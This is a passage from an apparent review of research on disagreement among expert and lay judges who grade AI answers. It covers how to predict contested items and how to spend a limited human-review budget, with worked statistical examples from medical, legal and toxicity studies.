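The chance figures are calculated from the other two columns. In Munich, the specialists disagreed on 17% of Level 1 questions and 39% of Level 3 questions, but kappa fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. Complex questions have more possible answers, so two people have more ways to differ and are less likely to agree by chance.

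The American data don't show the same decline. Kappa more than doubled between Levels 1 and 2, then hardly changed. The Level 1 kappa is low mostly because of the base rate, since 72.5% of the answers at that level were "False". The Level 3 figure comes from only 14 questions. The evidence that complexity divides experts is therefore modest and comes from one hospital. Medical specialty seems to matter even less, at least in the HealthBench data, where it explained almost none of the disagreement.

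Most of the Munich disagreements were also harmless. A senior haematologist settled 143 cases and sorted them by type. In 56 the two answers meant the same thing, and in 52 one specialist had made a slip that wouldn't affect a clinical decision. Only 12 (8.4%) were clinically significant, meaning the two answers implied different care. The remaining cases involved ambiguous questions or records, different levels of detail, or one specialist who gave no answer. The haematologist had also drafted the questions, and nobody else independently sorted the disagreements, so another reader might have classified them differently.

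Comparing an AI system's error rate with the rate at which experts disagree can make the system look better than it is if severity is ignored. The AI system in this study made errors on 12.2% of questions, and 33 of its 57 errors were clinically significant. The specialists disagreed on 13.6% of questions, counting only disagreements in which one of them was wrong or they reached different conclusions, and 12 of those 64 disagreements were clinically significant.

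### Experts who contradict themselves

Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment that shows how inconsistency makes expert judgments less accurate. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used only information the clinicians also had, but applied the same weights every time.

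Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, asked which cases experts are inconsistent about. They started from a simple model of a yes-or-no decision:

- A case contains many cues, and a fraction p of them point to the correct answer.
- The expert notices a small odd number of cues at random and goes with the majority.
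- On a second reading the expert notices a fresh sample, which may point the other way.

If P is the chance of a correct verdict, the chance that the expert's two verdicts differ is:

chance of contradiction = 2 × P × (1 − P)

Suppose a radiologist notices five cues in an image that does show cancer. If 90% of the cues in the image point to cancer, she will say "cancer" 99% of the time and contradict herself on about 2% of repeat readings. If only 60% do, she will say "cancer" 68% of the time and contradict herself on 43% of repeat readings.

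Two different radiologists who follow this model also disagree with probability 2 × P × (1 − P). Panel members with identical training, skill and values can therefore disagree about an image, because the evidence in it is mixed and each person may happen to notice different parts.

Litvinova and colleagues tested the model's predictions on two sets of repeated readings. In one, 102 radiologists read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and typically changed their verdict on 21% of them. In the other, 13 doctors read 300 images of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and changed their verdict on 13%. As predicted, the experts contradicted themselves most on the images they had disagreed about the first time. Inconsistency also varied much more between images than between experts, so replacing an inconsistent reader would probably help less than hoped.

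The result counts against the idea that experts disagree about these images because two groups of them follow firm but opposite rules. Experts with firm rules would give the same verdict each time they saw the same image. Experts who judge the tone of a reply to a distressed person might still have firm rules, because that judgment depends less on noticing a detail such as a shadow.

Experts were also less confident about the contested images, although they didn't know how their colleagues had voted. Their confidence reflected how strongly the evidence favored one answer, even when most experts were wrong, though the spine data contained too few such cases to be conclusive. This fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy. When an expert gives two conflicting verdicts, the more confident one is usually more likely to be right, but it is usually less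 likely to be right if the case misleads most experts.

### Psychiatrists and doctors grading AI answers

Jafari and colleagues studied a task with few of the conditions for skilled intuition. Three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They had detailed descriptions of every score and a 90-minute practice session, but they still agreed little. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the answer stated an AI system's limits) to 0.295 for active listening.

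In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and tended to pass any answer that couldn't. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and had the most demanding standards. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error.

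The interviews support that conclusion better than the statistics do. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the paper interprets as some psychiatrists scoring high when others scored low. But alpha also falls below zero when judges use different parts of the scale. If one judge gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither was responding to differences between the answers. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, while Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8. Much of this gap is level noise, and a rule about what an AI system must disclose might have removed it.

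The claim that C was consistently severe is also uncertain. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. C gave the highest scores on both, so C thought the answers were either safer or more dangerous than the other two raters did, depending on which description is right.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points, slightly more than the 0.598 for suicide and self-harm, which Jafari and colleagues emphasise as the most divisive topic. They disagreed least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.461, so the most and least contested topics differed by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists didn't rate any answers twice, so the study can't separate firm convictions from passing impressions. Jafari and colleagues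 also deliberately chose three people with different specialties and outlooks, which probably increased the disagreement.

Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), doctors in China checked AI answers against 30 yes-or-no criteria written for each medical case, many of which named specific drugs, doses or test results. Two independent groups, one of 90 mostly junior doctors and one of 45 more senior ones, made 82,500 paired decisions. Their agreement averaged 0.772 on macro-F1, which weights met and missed criteria equally. Both groups marked about half the criteria as met, so this score should be close to the percentage agreement, and kappa would be roughly 0.54. The corresponding kappa for HealthBench, whose 34 criteria were more general, was a little under 0.4.

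Agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which AI model had written the answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some models write plausible answers that leave important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, so doctors differ over whether a criterion has been met. The number of doctors could also explain the range. The senior group had 21 to 31 doctors for each of the four models with the highest agreement and 4 to 12 for each of the other seven, so a few unusual doctors could have lowered agreement for those seven whatever the answers were like.

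### Lawyers and law examiners

Legal scholars have studied disagreement among graders since long before AI. A survey by Nagl (2026), *SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers*, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. With so many graders, the extremes are bound to be far apart. If the grades followed a bell curve, two typical graders would differ by about two points.

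In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays, and the reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58. Three reviewers of German case solutions in a recent benchmark reached 0.63. These figures are about twice the psychiatrists', but law examiners may not be twice as consistent, because exam scripts can range from hopeless to excellent and a wide spread in quality raises the intraclass correlation.

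Agreement on AI-written legal texts can be hard to interpret because nearly all of them get high marks. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave AI summaries of court judgments identical scores between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the scale. In *LP-Eval* (2026), a law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law rated AI statements of legal principles, and their agreement was 0.96 on Gwet's AC1. Both sets of ratings were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale, so they are weak evidence of whether the raters would agree on which texts were bad.

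Agreement among experts also depends on what they are asked to judge. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) divided AI answers into separate pieces of information before legal experts graded them. Agreement about correctness rose by 11%, but agreement about relevance stayed low. Dividing an answer lets two lawyers check the same fact, but they may still disagree about whether the client needed it. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each technical document's compliance with the EU's AI Act, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.651.

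German examination law allows some disagreement between examiners. As Nagl explains, each examiner may set their own standards for a task but must apply them equally to every script. Examiners also may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from theirs. By contrast, developers who average expert grades usually try to remove differences between experts and rarely check whether each expert is consistent.

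### Experts and lay judges on the same material

Researchers can tell whether hiring experts helps only if they give experts and lay judges the same items. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes an experiment that compared experts with novices on a moderately unstructured problem. The experts looked at fewer but more informative facts, and their judgments were more accurate and closer together. The paper argues that experts' advantage should be greatest on problems of this kind and smaller on very clear problems, where novices presumably do well too, and on very unclear ones, where experts have little to apply their knowledge to.

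The comparison of literary excerpts fits part of this account, since readers with graduate training in writing agreed far more than general readers. Among Norwegian grant reviewers, however, topic specialists disagreed more than the others. Jafari and colleagues also cite earlier research in which experts often failed to resolve crowdworkers' disagreements and added new ones that came from their professional outlooks.

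Experts seem most likely to reduce disagreement when their knowledge settles the question, such as whether a dose is safe. When the question is how cautious or warm a reply should be, their training may give them more reasons to disagree.

Where a correct answer already exists, developers may not need experts for every grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers judged AI answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, and according to the paper, the judging didn't require specialised legal knowledge. But an expert had to write the official answer first, and a judge who relies on it may wrongly reject a sound answer based on different reasoning.

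## Predicting which items will be contested

Paying several people to judge every item is expensive, and on many items they will agree. Developers would therefore like a program that flags which unjudged items are likely to divide judges. The Venire system does this for forum moderators. Researchers have also tried it on medical images, chatbot answers and offensive comments, with mixed success.

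Suppose a fifth of items are contested and the developer can send only a third of all items to a second judge. Choosing at random would catch a third of the contested items. Using a program's scores to choose the items most likely to be contested would catch about 44% of them if the program's AUC is 0.6, and about two-thirds if it is 0.78. These figures assume that the scores for contested and uncontested items follow two bell curves of equal width.

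### Training on the disagreement itself

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, reached 0.78 on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy. Most photographs had one to three grades. Doctors disagreed on more than 20% of the photographs about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

The obvious approach is to train a diagnosis classifier, which gives a probability for each grade, and treat an image as contested if the probabilities are spread out. Raghu and colleagues instead trained a model directly on whether the doctors had disagreed. One of their measures of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image will differ:

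disagreement = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each grade)

If half the doctors choose "mild" and half choose "moderate", the disagreement is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

Their argument for the direct approach assumes that doctors know things the model doesn't, such as the patient's medical history. For example, there might be two kinds of photograph. With the first kind, the history determines the decision, so every doctor refers the same half of the patients. With the second kind, the history doesn't help, and each doctor is equally likely to refer the patient or not.

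| Kind of photograph | Actual disagreement | Classifier's probabilities | Disagreement computed from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| History settles it | 0 | 50% refer, 50% don't | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous to every doctor | 0.5 | 50% refer, 50% don't | 0.5 |

The classifier route averages the verdicts over all patients whose photographs look alike, then computes disagreement from that average. A model trained directly on disagreement learns the average, over those same patients, of the disagreement within each case, so it can give the first kind of photograph a 0 and the second a 0.5. Mixing two groups of verdicts never produces less disagreement than the groups have on average (Jensen's inequality), so the classifier route overestimates disagreement whenever the hidden information affects the verdicts. The overestimate equals the variance in the chance of receiving each verdict, calculated across patients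 whose photographs look alike and summed over the verdicts. In the first row that chance is either 0 or 1, so the variance is 0.25 for each of the two verdicts and 0.5 in total.

Overestimating by the same amount on every image wouldn't affect the choice of which ones to recheck, because the ranking, and so the AUC, would stay the same. The classifier approach makes that choice worse when hidden information matters more for some images than for others.

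On the retinal images, the direct model had an AUC of 0.781, compared with 0.734 for a simple classifier and 0.766 for an improved one, so its advantage over the best alternative was small. The direct model also depended on a classifier, because too few images had more than one grade to train a large network from scratch. The researchers instead trained a small network on features that a diagnosis network had already learned.

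Hidden information may not be the only reason the direct approach works. In another test, Raghu and colleagues blurred photographs of house numbers and generated labels that disagreed more often on blurrier images. Nothing was hidden from the model, yet the direct approach reached an AUC of 0.880, compared with 0.758 for the classifier approach.

They also tested the retinal models on a smaller set of images, most of which had more than ten individual grades as well as a grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The best direct model had an AUC of 0.810 for predicting whether the majority grade would differ from the agreed grade. When the majority had seen no disease, the AUC was 0.846. Prediction is most useful in that case, because in Krause and colleagues' study nearly all the serious cases that the majority missed had received a grade of no retinopathy. Ranking images by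 the model's score was about as accurate as ranking them by the grades of five doctors.

### Reward models with a spread

When an ordinary reward model gives two answers nearly equal rewards, judges may see a tie or be sharply split. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these cases by training a reward model to output two numbers per answer, a mean μ and a spread σ. The difference between the rewards of answers A and B then follows a bell curve:

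reward of A − reward of B ~ Normal(μA − μB, σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

The second term is the variance. The correlation ρ reflects that a judge who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other too. In training, the researchers set ρ according to the share of judges who called the pair a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

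For example, suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is 0. If both spreads are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of judges will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both spreads are 1.5, it predicts 19% ties, with 24% of judges significantly preferring each answer. An ordinary reward model would treat the two pairs the same.

The researchers flagged a pair as contested when the two means were close and the spreads were large. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict the whole distribution of the judges' 1-to-5 scores and used it to flag answers likely to get both 1s and 5s. For ordinary reward models, they flagged pairs whose two rewards were close.

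| Reward model | AUC on MultiPref | AUC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every judge's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Nemotron, a large public model | 0.400 | not tested |
| Mean and spread | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | not tested | 0.648 |

Modelling the spread did not reduce accuracy on MultiPref, where the model picked the answer that judges preferred 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best ordinary model. But the AUC of 0.615 is modest, and it is uncertain because the test set had 500 pairs. If about 11% of them were strongly contested, as in MultiPref as a whole, the true value could easily be 0.08 higher or lower.

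The scores below 0.5 mean that ordinary reward models tended to give contested pairs larger gaps than other pairs. This makes sense if many of the other pairs were near ties between similar answers, while the answers that strongly split judges were very different. A developer could treat a large gap as the warning sign, which would raise Nemotron's score from 0.400 to 0.600, almost matching the model built for the purpose. The same reversal would give the Bradley–Terry models only 0.51 to 0.56, so it isn't a reliable substitute for that model.

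### Asking a language model

Developers who already use an AI judge may not be able to rely on its ties to identify contested items. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner on 73.8% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones, so its ties are useless as warnings there. On HelpSteer2, treating ties as warnings would flag 43% of the contested pairs and 35% of the agreed ones, which is slightly better than chance, but the advantage disappears on pairs where both sides felt strongly.

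On contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the AI judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a company designed its chatbot to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal, the chatbot would score badly with this judge, even though people were split on the same pairs.

But the AI judge's task was to pick the better answer, and a model might predict disagreement better if asked how people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models of five sizes what share of people would apply a given label. The items came from a hate speech collection, HelpSteer2, and posts labeled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. Asking for a percentage worked much better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers.

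The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models that developers had trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items that had strongly divided people, the reasoning models' estimates were further from the true shares than the chat models' in 82% of 50 matched comparisons. Making some of the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped. Prompting an ordinary chat model to reason step by step did improve its estimates, so the problem seems to come from the training rather than from reasoning itself. In 40 outputs the researchers read, the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds.

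Flagging depends on how well a model separates contested items from the rest, so this result matters less for flagging than it may seem. The researchers chose strongly divided items whose minority share was between a third and a half. A program that answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 percentage points on these items, even though it couldn't tell a contested item from any other. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did worse than that. The reasoning models were off by 22 to 26 points on average, depending on the dataset, and the chat models that reasoned step by step were off by 19 to 24. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models were not reliably better or worse than the chat models at separating contested items from the rest.

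Ni and colleagues tested models from the DeepSeek-R1 generation of early 2025. Current models are far more capable, but they may not be better at predicting disagreement. In the study, increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more consistently than predictions of how divided people would be.

### Toxicity and sentiment

Disagreement should be easier to predict for offensive language than for chatbot answers, because judges answer the same question about every comment. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models on the text of comments from three collections and compared the predicted spread of ratings with the actual one. The correlation was about 0.3 for toxicity, between 0.34 and 0.39 for offensiveness, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for hate speech. The hate speech comments had about 11 ratings each and the others four or five, so the correlation for hate speech may be higher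 partly because the actual spread was measured with less noise.

Predicting the spread directly worked no better overall than predicting the full distribution of ratings and computing the spread from it. Raghu and colleagues' result favors direct prediction, but their theorem doesn't predict an advantage here because the judges read the same comment that the model received and so had no extra information about the item.

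The models' F1 of 0.92 at detecting any disagreement about toxicity is very weak evidence that they can predict which comments will be contested. F1 combines the share of contested items found with the share of flags that are correct. Around 85% of the comments in the study had at least some disagreement, so a program that flagged every comment would also score 0.92.

The models did worst on the comments a developer would most want to find. To measure how evenly judges had split between the two ends of the scale, Zhang and Çöltekin used an index that runs from 0 to 1:

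opposition = 2 × (smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − middle share)

One comment in the data condemns men who call their girlfriends "bitches and hoes". Three judges rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, so its index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. For comments with an index near 1, the models predicted about 0.4. Some of these underestimates may be sensible, because with so few ratings per comment, some even splits happen by chance, and a second panel would probably divide less evenly.

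A predictor trained on one set of judgments may not work on another. Maurer and colleagues modeled individual ratings, not disagreement, but their results show whether patterns recur across judges and comments. When they divided one collection's judges into two similar halves who had rated the same comments, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another collection, no property of the text had an effect in more than one of three subsets with different comments and judges. Whether a judge personally minded seeing the comment or wanted it removed did have a recurring effect, but a developer can't know this without asking the judge. Some patterns also arose by chance from which judges rated which comments. In one collection, comments with many slang words and misspellings happened to go to more Hindu judges, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model could easily learn from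 this that slang predicts low ratings, but the pattern would disappear if the comments were assigned to different judges.

Disagreement can also depend on how far apart in time people label the same item. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets collected as Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement (kappa) hardly varied with the length of the tweet, from 0.77 for the shortest to 0.73 for the longest, and was the same whether or not a language detector ranked Setswana as the most likely language. But it was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart.

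The researchers conclude that scheduling and fatigue matter more than the difficulty of the tweets. However, length and language are crude measures of difficulty, and most disagreements were between negative and neutral. The students may also have talked to each other when they worked at the same time, although they couldn't see each other's labels on the screen. The later batches had longer gaps but also more signs of careless work, such as long runs of the same label, so the gaps may not have caused the disagreement. Still, a predictor trained on these labels would learn partly from the students' timetable, since the same tweet might count as contested if labelled in May but not if labelled in March.

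### Why retinal images are easier than chatbot answers

The AUC for predicting contested items was 0.78 for retinal images, at most 0.65 for pairs of chatbot answers, and only 0.58 for HealthBench answers when predicting from surface features. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each study defined a contested item differently. The mix of items also matters. An image collection with many plainly healthy eyes gives a predictor easy cases to rank as unlikely to be contested, whereas Choi's sentence features reached 0.61 on a set containing only sentences that had already divided judges.

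More judges per item can't explain the advantage of images, since most of the photographs had three grades or fewer and every MultiPref pair had four verdicts. More training data probably doesn't explain it either, because Raghu and colleagues found that performance hardly changed once they used at least 30% of their data.

Disagreement is easier to predict for retinal images than for chatbot answers, probably because the same few doubts recur across thousands of images, such as whether a red dot is a microaneurysm or a speck of dust. Doctors also grade every image on the same scale, and the evidence that divides them is often visible in the photograph. Two chatbot answers may divide people over length, a missing fact about the user or the tone of a refusal, and the next pair may raise none of these issues. The verdict also depends heavily on things that aren't in the text, such as whether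 the judge likes lists.

Ni and colleagues' study offers some support, because they trained the same small language models on several text tasks. The better model's predicted variance had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual variance on hate speech, but only 0.02 on HelpSteer2. Both tasks use text, so images can't be the whole explanation. But most posts in the hate speech task are presumably harmless to everyone, so a model can find many of the contested ones just by detecting hostile words. The small models were also poor at predicting which HelpSteer2 answer most people preferred, so they may have failed to predict the variance because they weren't capable enough to interpret the answers. The best prompted language model, with no training on the human votes, reached a correlation of 0.23 on HelpSteer2.

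Xu and Jurgens observe that research on modelling disagreement has focused more on the judges than on the item and the design of the task. One useful experiment would keep the chatbot answers and the judges the same and vary only the question put to the judges. They could say which answer is better overall, then score both answers on narrow criteria with written definitions. If the same program predicted disagreement about the narrow scores much better, the broad wording of the overall question would be the main obstacle. If it predicted both equally badly, the variety of the answers would more likely be the problem.

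## Where to spend a limited budget of human review

Suppose a developer has 1,000 AI answers to grade and can pay for 3,000 judgments. Three judges per answer is the simplest plan, but judges will agree about most answers, so many of those votes will add little. There are three rival rules for spending the money better:

- Add judges where people split. One or two votes are usually enough to reveal a verdict that nearly everyone shares, so an extra vote is most informative where opinions vary.
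- Add information where it could end the split. If ten judges don't know what the user wanted, they will make ten guesses, and finding out may cost less than an eleventh vote.
- Check where judges may agree and be wrong. A split at least warns the developer that something is unclear. A mistake that every judge makes goes into the training data as a unanimous verdict.

### Adding judges to contested items

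A short calculation supports adding judges where they disagree. Let v be the variance of different judges' scores on one item. If k people judge it independently, the error variance of their average is v/k, and one more judge reduces it by roughly v/k². To minimize total error, a developer should move judgments from items where v/k² is low to items where it is high, until it is equal everywhere. That happens when k is proportional to the square root of v.

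For a yes-or-no question, v is the share of judges who say yes times the share who say no. Suppose the developer can buy 600 judgments for 200 answers, 100 with a v of 0.04 (a split of about 96–4) and 100 with a v of 0.16 (a split of 80–20). The table gives the error variance for one answer of each kind.

| Judges per answer | Clearer answer | More contested answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
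| 2 and 4 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.072 |

The best plan assigns judges in proportion to the square root of the variance in their scores. That variance is 0.16 for contested answers and 0.04 for the others, so each contested answer gets twice as many judges. This reduces the error by 10% compared with giving every answer the same number of judges. Giving contested answers five times as many judges produces more error than an equal split.

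The gains can't be much larger for yes-or-no questions. For these, v is at most 0.25, when judges split evenly, and the rule gives an evenly split item only 25% more judges than one that splits 80–20.

The calculation also assumes that the developer wants to know what share of people would say yes. If only the majority verdict matters, adding judges to closely divided items is a poor use of the budget. On an 80–20 item, going from one judge to three raises the chance of finding the majority verdict from 80% to 90%. On a 52–48 item, going from three judges to 25 raises it only from 53% to about 58%.

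For numerical scores, the formula that gave the reliability of four doctors' average rating of hospital deaths, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, also shows how many judges a developer needs. Solving it for k gives the number required to reach a target reliability R:

k = R / (1 − R) × (1 − ICC) / ICC

Hesselberg and colleagues cite an early study of reviews for the US National Science Foundation, in which single-reviewer ICCs ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 good, and reaching it would take 15 reviewers at the low end of that range and six at the high end. The psychiatrists who rated how clearly AI answers stated an AI system's limits had an ICC of 0.087, so reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists. It would be much cheaper to try a clearer rule about what the system must disclose before adding psychiatrists.

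### Finding out which tasks are difficult

The square-root rule requires the developer to know v before collecting the judgments that would reveal it. A few initial votes are a poor guide to v, because three judges will all agree 52% of the time on an item that splits judges 80–20 overall.

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested a program that learns the difficulty of each task while it spends the budget. Their tasks were survey questions, and the aim was to estimate the average human answer to each. An AI model first predicts people's answers, and human answers then correct its predictions. A question's difficulty is the variance that remains after the program makes the best use of the AI predictions. If the difficulties were known, the best plan would be:

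human labels for a question ∝ √(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

The program buys three labels per question, then buys more labels one at a time, each where the predicted reduction in error per dollar is largest. It gives extra weight to questions whose difficulty is still uncertain.

On 100 simulated questions, the program matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The real survey had less room for improvement because the expected error of equal allocation was only about 10% above that of the best possible plan, compared with 36% in the simulation.

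On the real survey, equal allocation was more accurate below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. The trouble was mainly with yes-or-no questions, which looked easy if the early answers leaned heavily one way, so the program collected fewer labels for them while its estimates were still wrong. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result by Cai and Rafi, who showed that a small pilot can make targeted allocation less efficient than equal allocation.

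A developer can use AI scores instead of a pilot, but the plan then depends on the AI judge's confidence. In an example from *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), near-certain AI scores implied that one group of items had little variance, which cut its quota from 25 human labels to five. If an AI judge is confident but wrong, this method reduces human review of the items it misjudges.

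Importance and cost may matter more than difficulty. In scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed so that all three varied together, the program's error was up to 40% lower than under equal allocation. By their formula, a medical answer that matters nine times as much as a restaurant recommendation should get three times as many judges if people disagree equally about both. Overseers can decide which mistakes would do the most damage without running a pilot study.

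### More items or more judges per item

Developers often want an average over many items, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people find acceptable. In that case they should usually judge more answers instead of judging each answer more often. Let b be the variance in acceptability between answers and v the average variance between judges of the same answer. With a budget of B judgments and k judges per answer, the error variance of the average is:

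(b × k + v) / B

This grows with k, so one judge per answer is best as long as new answers cost nothing. If b is 0.15 and v is 0.10, 600 judgments give a standard error of 2.0 percentage points when spread over 600 answers, and 3.0 points when three people judge each of 200 answers.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern in real ratings. Rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

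The best number of judges per item depends on whether the developer wants to know the majority opinion or how opinions are spread. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used patterns from five collections of human labels to simulate comparisons between a better and a worse AI model, and looked for the fewest labels that would reliably reveal the difference. When they scored the models against the majority vote, the best design had one or two judges per item in four of the five collections. When they compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's, the best designs had between 40 and 240 judges per item.

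*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes from this work that the usual one to five judges per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough for a reproducible test. The second claim needs caution. For toxic comments, the best design had 120 judges per comment and 1,000 labels in total, so it covered only about eight comments. That was enough in the simulation because the worse model's answers contained the same proportion of random noise on every item. A real model may do well on most comments and fail only on sarcastic ones, and a test of eight comments could easily include none of those. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected labels.

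### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to score every answer, so a developer can use people mainly to correct them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that AI scores can be useful even if they don't agree closely with human ratings. For example, if AI scores explain 30% of the variance in human ratings and cover a large pool of answers, the developer can estimate the average human rating equally well with about 30% fewer human reviews. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

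Training a reward model requires a label for each pair of answers, not just an average, so the developer has to choose which pairs people should see. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI model label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. They ranked the pairs by how much higher the reward model scored the answer the AI had chosen than the one it had rejected. At the bottom of the ranking, where the rejected answer scored clearly higher, they reversed the label automatically. They had people label the next most doubtful pairs, then retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

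On one collection of chatbot answers, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and each label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. On a collection of summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, and each label improved accuracy about five times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair.

These results show that people can correct an AI judge efficiently, but we can learn little from them about disagreement between people, because the test counts one human preference per pair as correct. The method can also miss a mistake that the AI model makes throughout the data, because the reward model will learn the mistake as a pattern and strongly support the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check some of the best-supported labels, but the check covers less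 than 0.1% of the data.

How much human review an AI system needs also depends on how well its confidence predicts its mistakes. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), AI systems audited patient records, for example checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a policy determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, presumably because its confidence predicted its mistakes better.

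Both figures are higher than the target seems to require. If clinicians never made mistakes, reviewing a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise its average to 76%. Much of the review beyond that probably provides a statistical safety margin or allows for clinicians' mistakes.

### Splits that more judges can't settle

Suppose 60% of people find a joke about religion offensive. Ten judges would estimate that share to within about 30 percentage points, and 1,000 judges to within about three. However many judges there are, the developer still needs a policy for which jokes a chatbot should tell, such as refusing any that offend more than a quarter of people.

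Once the developer has a policy, more judges become useful again, but mainly for cases close to the policy's limit rather than those where opinion is most evenly divided. Suppose the policy allows a joke to offend at most 25% of people. About 16 judges are enough to show that a joke offending 50% is over the limit, while a joke offending 30% would need about 340. The square-root rule would give slightly more judges to the joke that offends 50%.

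More votes are also a poor response to missing information. If judges split on whether coffee is good for someone because they don't know the person's blood pressure, extra votes only measure how many judges assumed it was normal.

If reviewers disagree because the guidelines lack a rule, one decision can settle many items. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments quote a slur in order to condemn it, and the guidelines don't cover quotation. Five more judges for each of those comments would take 2,500 judgments, and the same question would come up again in the next batch. One sentence in the guidelines would answer it for both batches. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between AI models to find weak points in the written instructions, then has experts revise the instructions instead of correcting labels one by one. A written rule is also easier for people to read and criticise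 than a model trained on experts' corrections.

The evidence for adding information is weaker than the argument for it, since context raised agreement by only a few percentage points in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues. A developer should therefore test the remedy on perhaps 50 contested items before paying for it everywhere. New judges should rate half the items with the extra information and half without. Comparing their votes with the old ones would mislead, because items chosen for split votes tend to look less divided on a second vote, with or without the extra information.

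Judges can help to sort disagreements by cause if the review form lets them say why a case is hard to judge. In the clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues describe, the possible verdicts include "Lack of Data" and "Medically Ambiguous" as well as yes and no. If human judges had the same options, the developer would know whether to look for another record.

### Mistakes that judges share

The formula v/k assumes that judges err independently. If part of their error is common to all of them, the error variance of their average is:

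c + (v − c) / k

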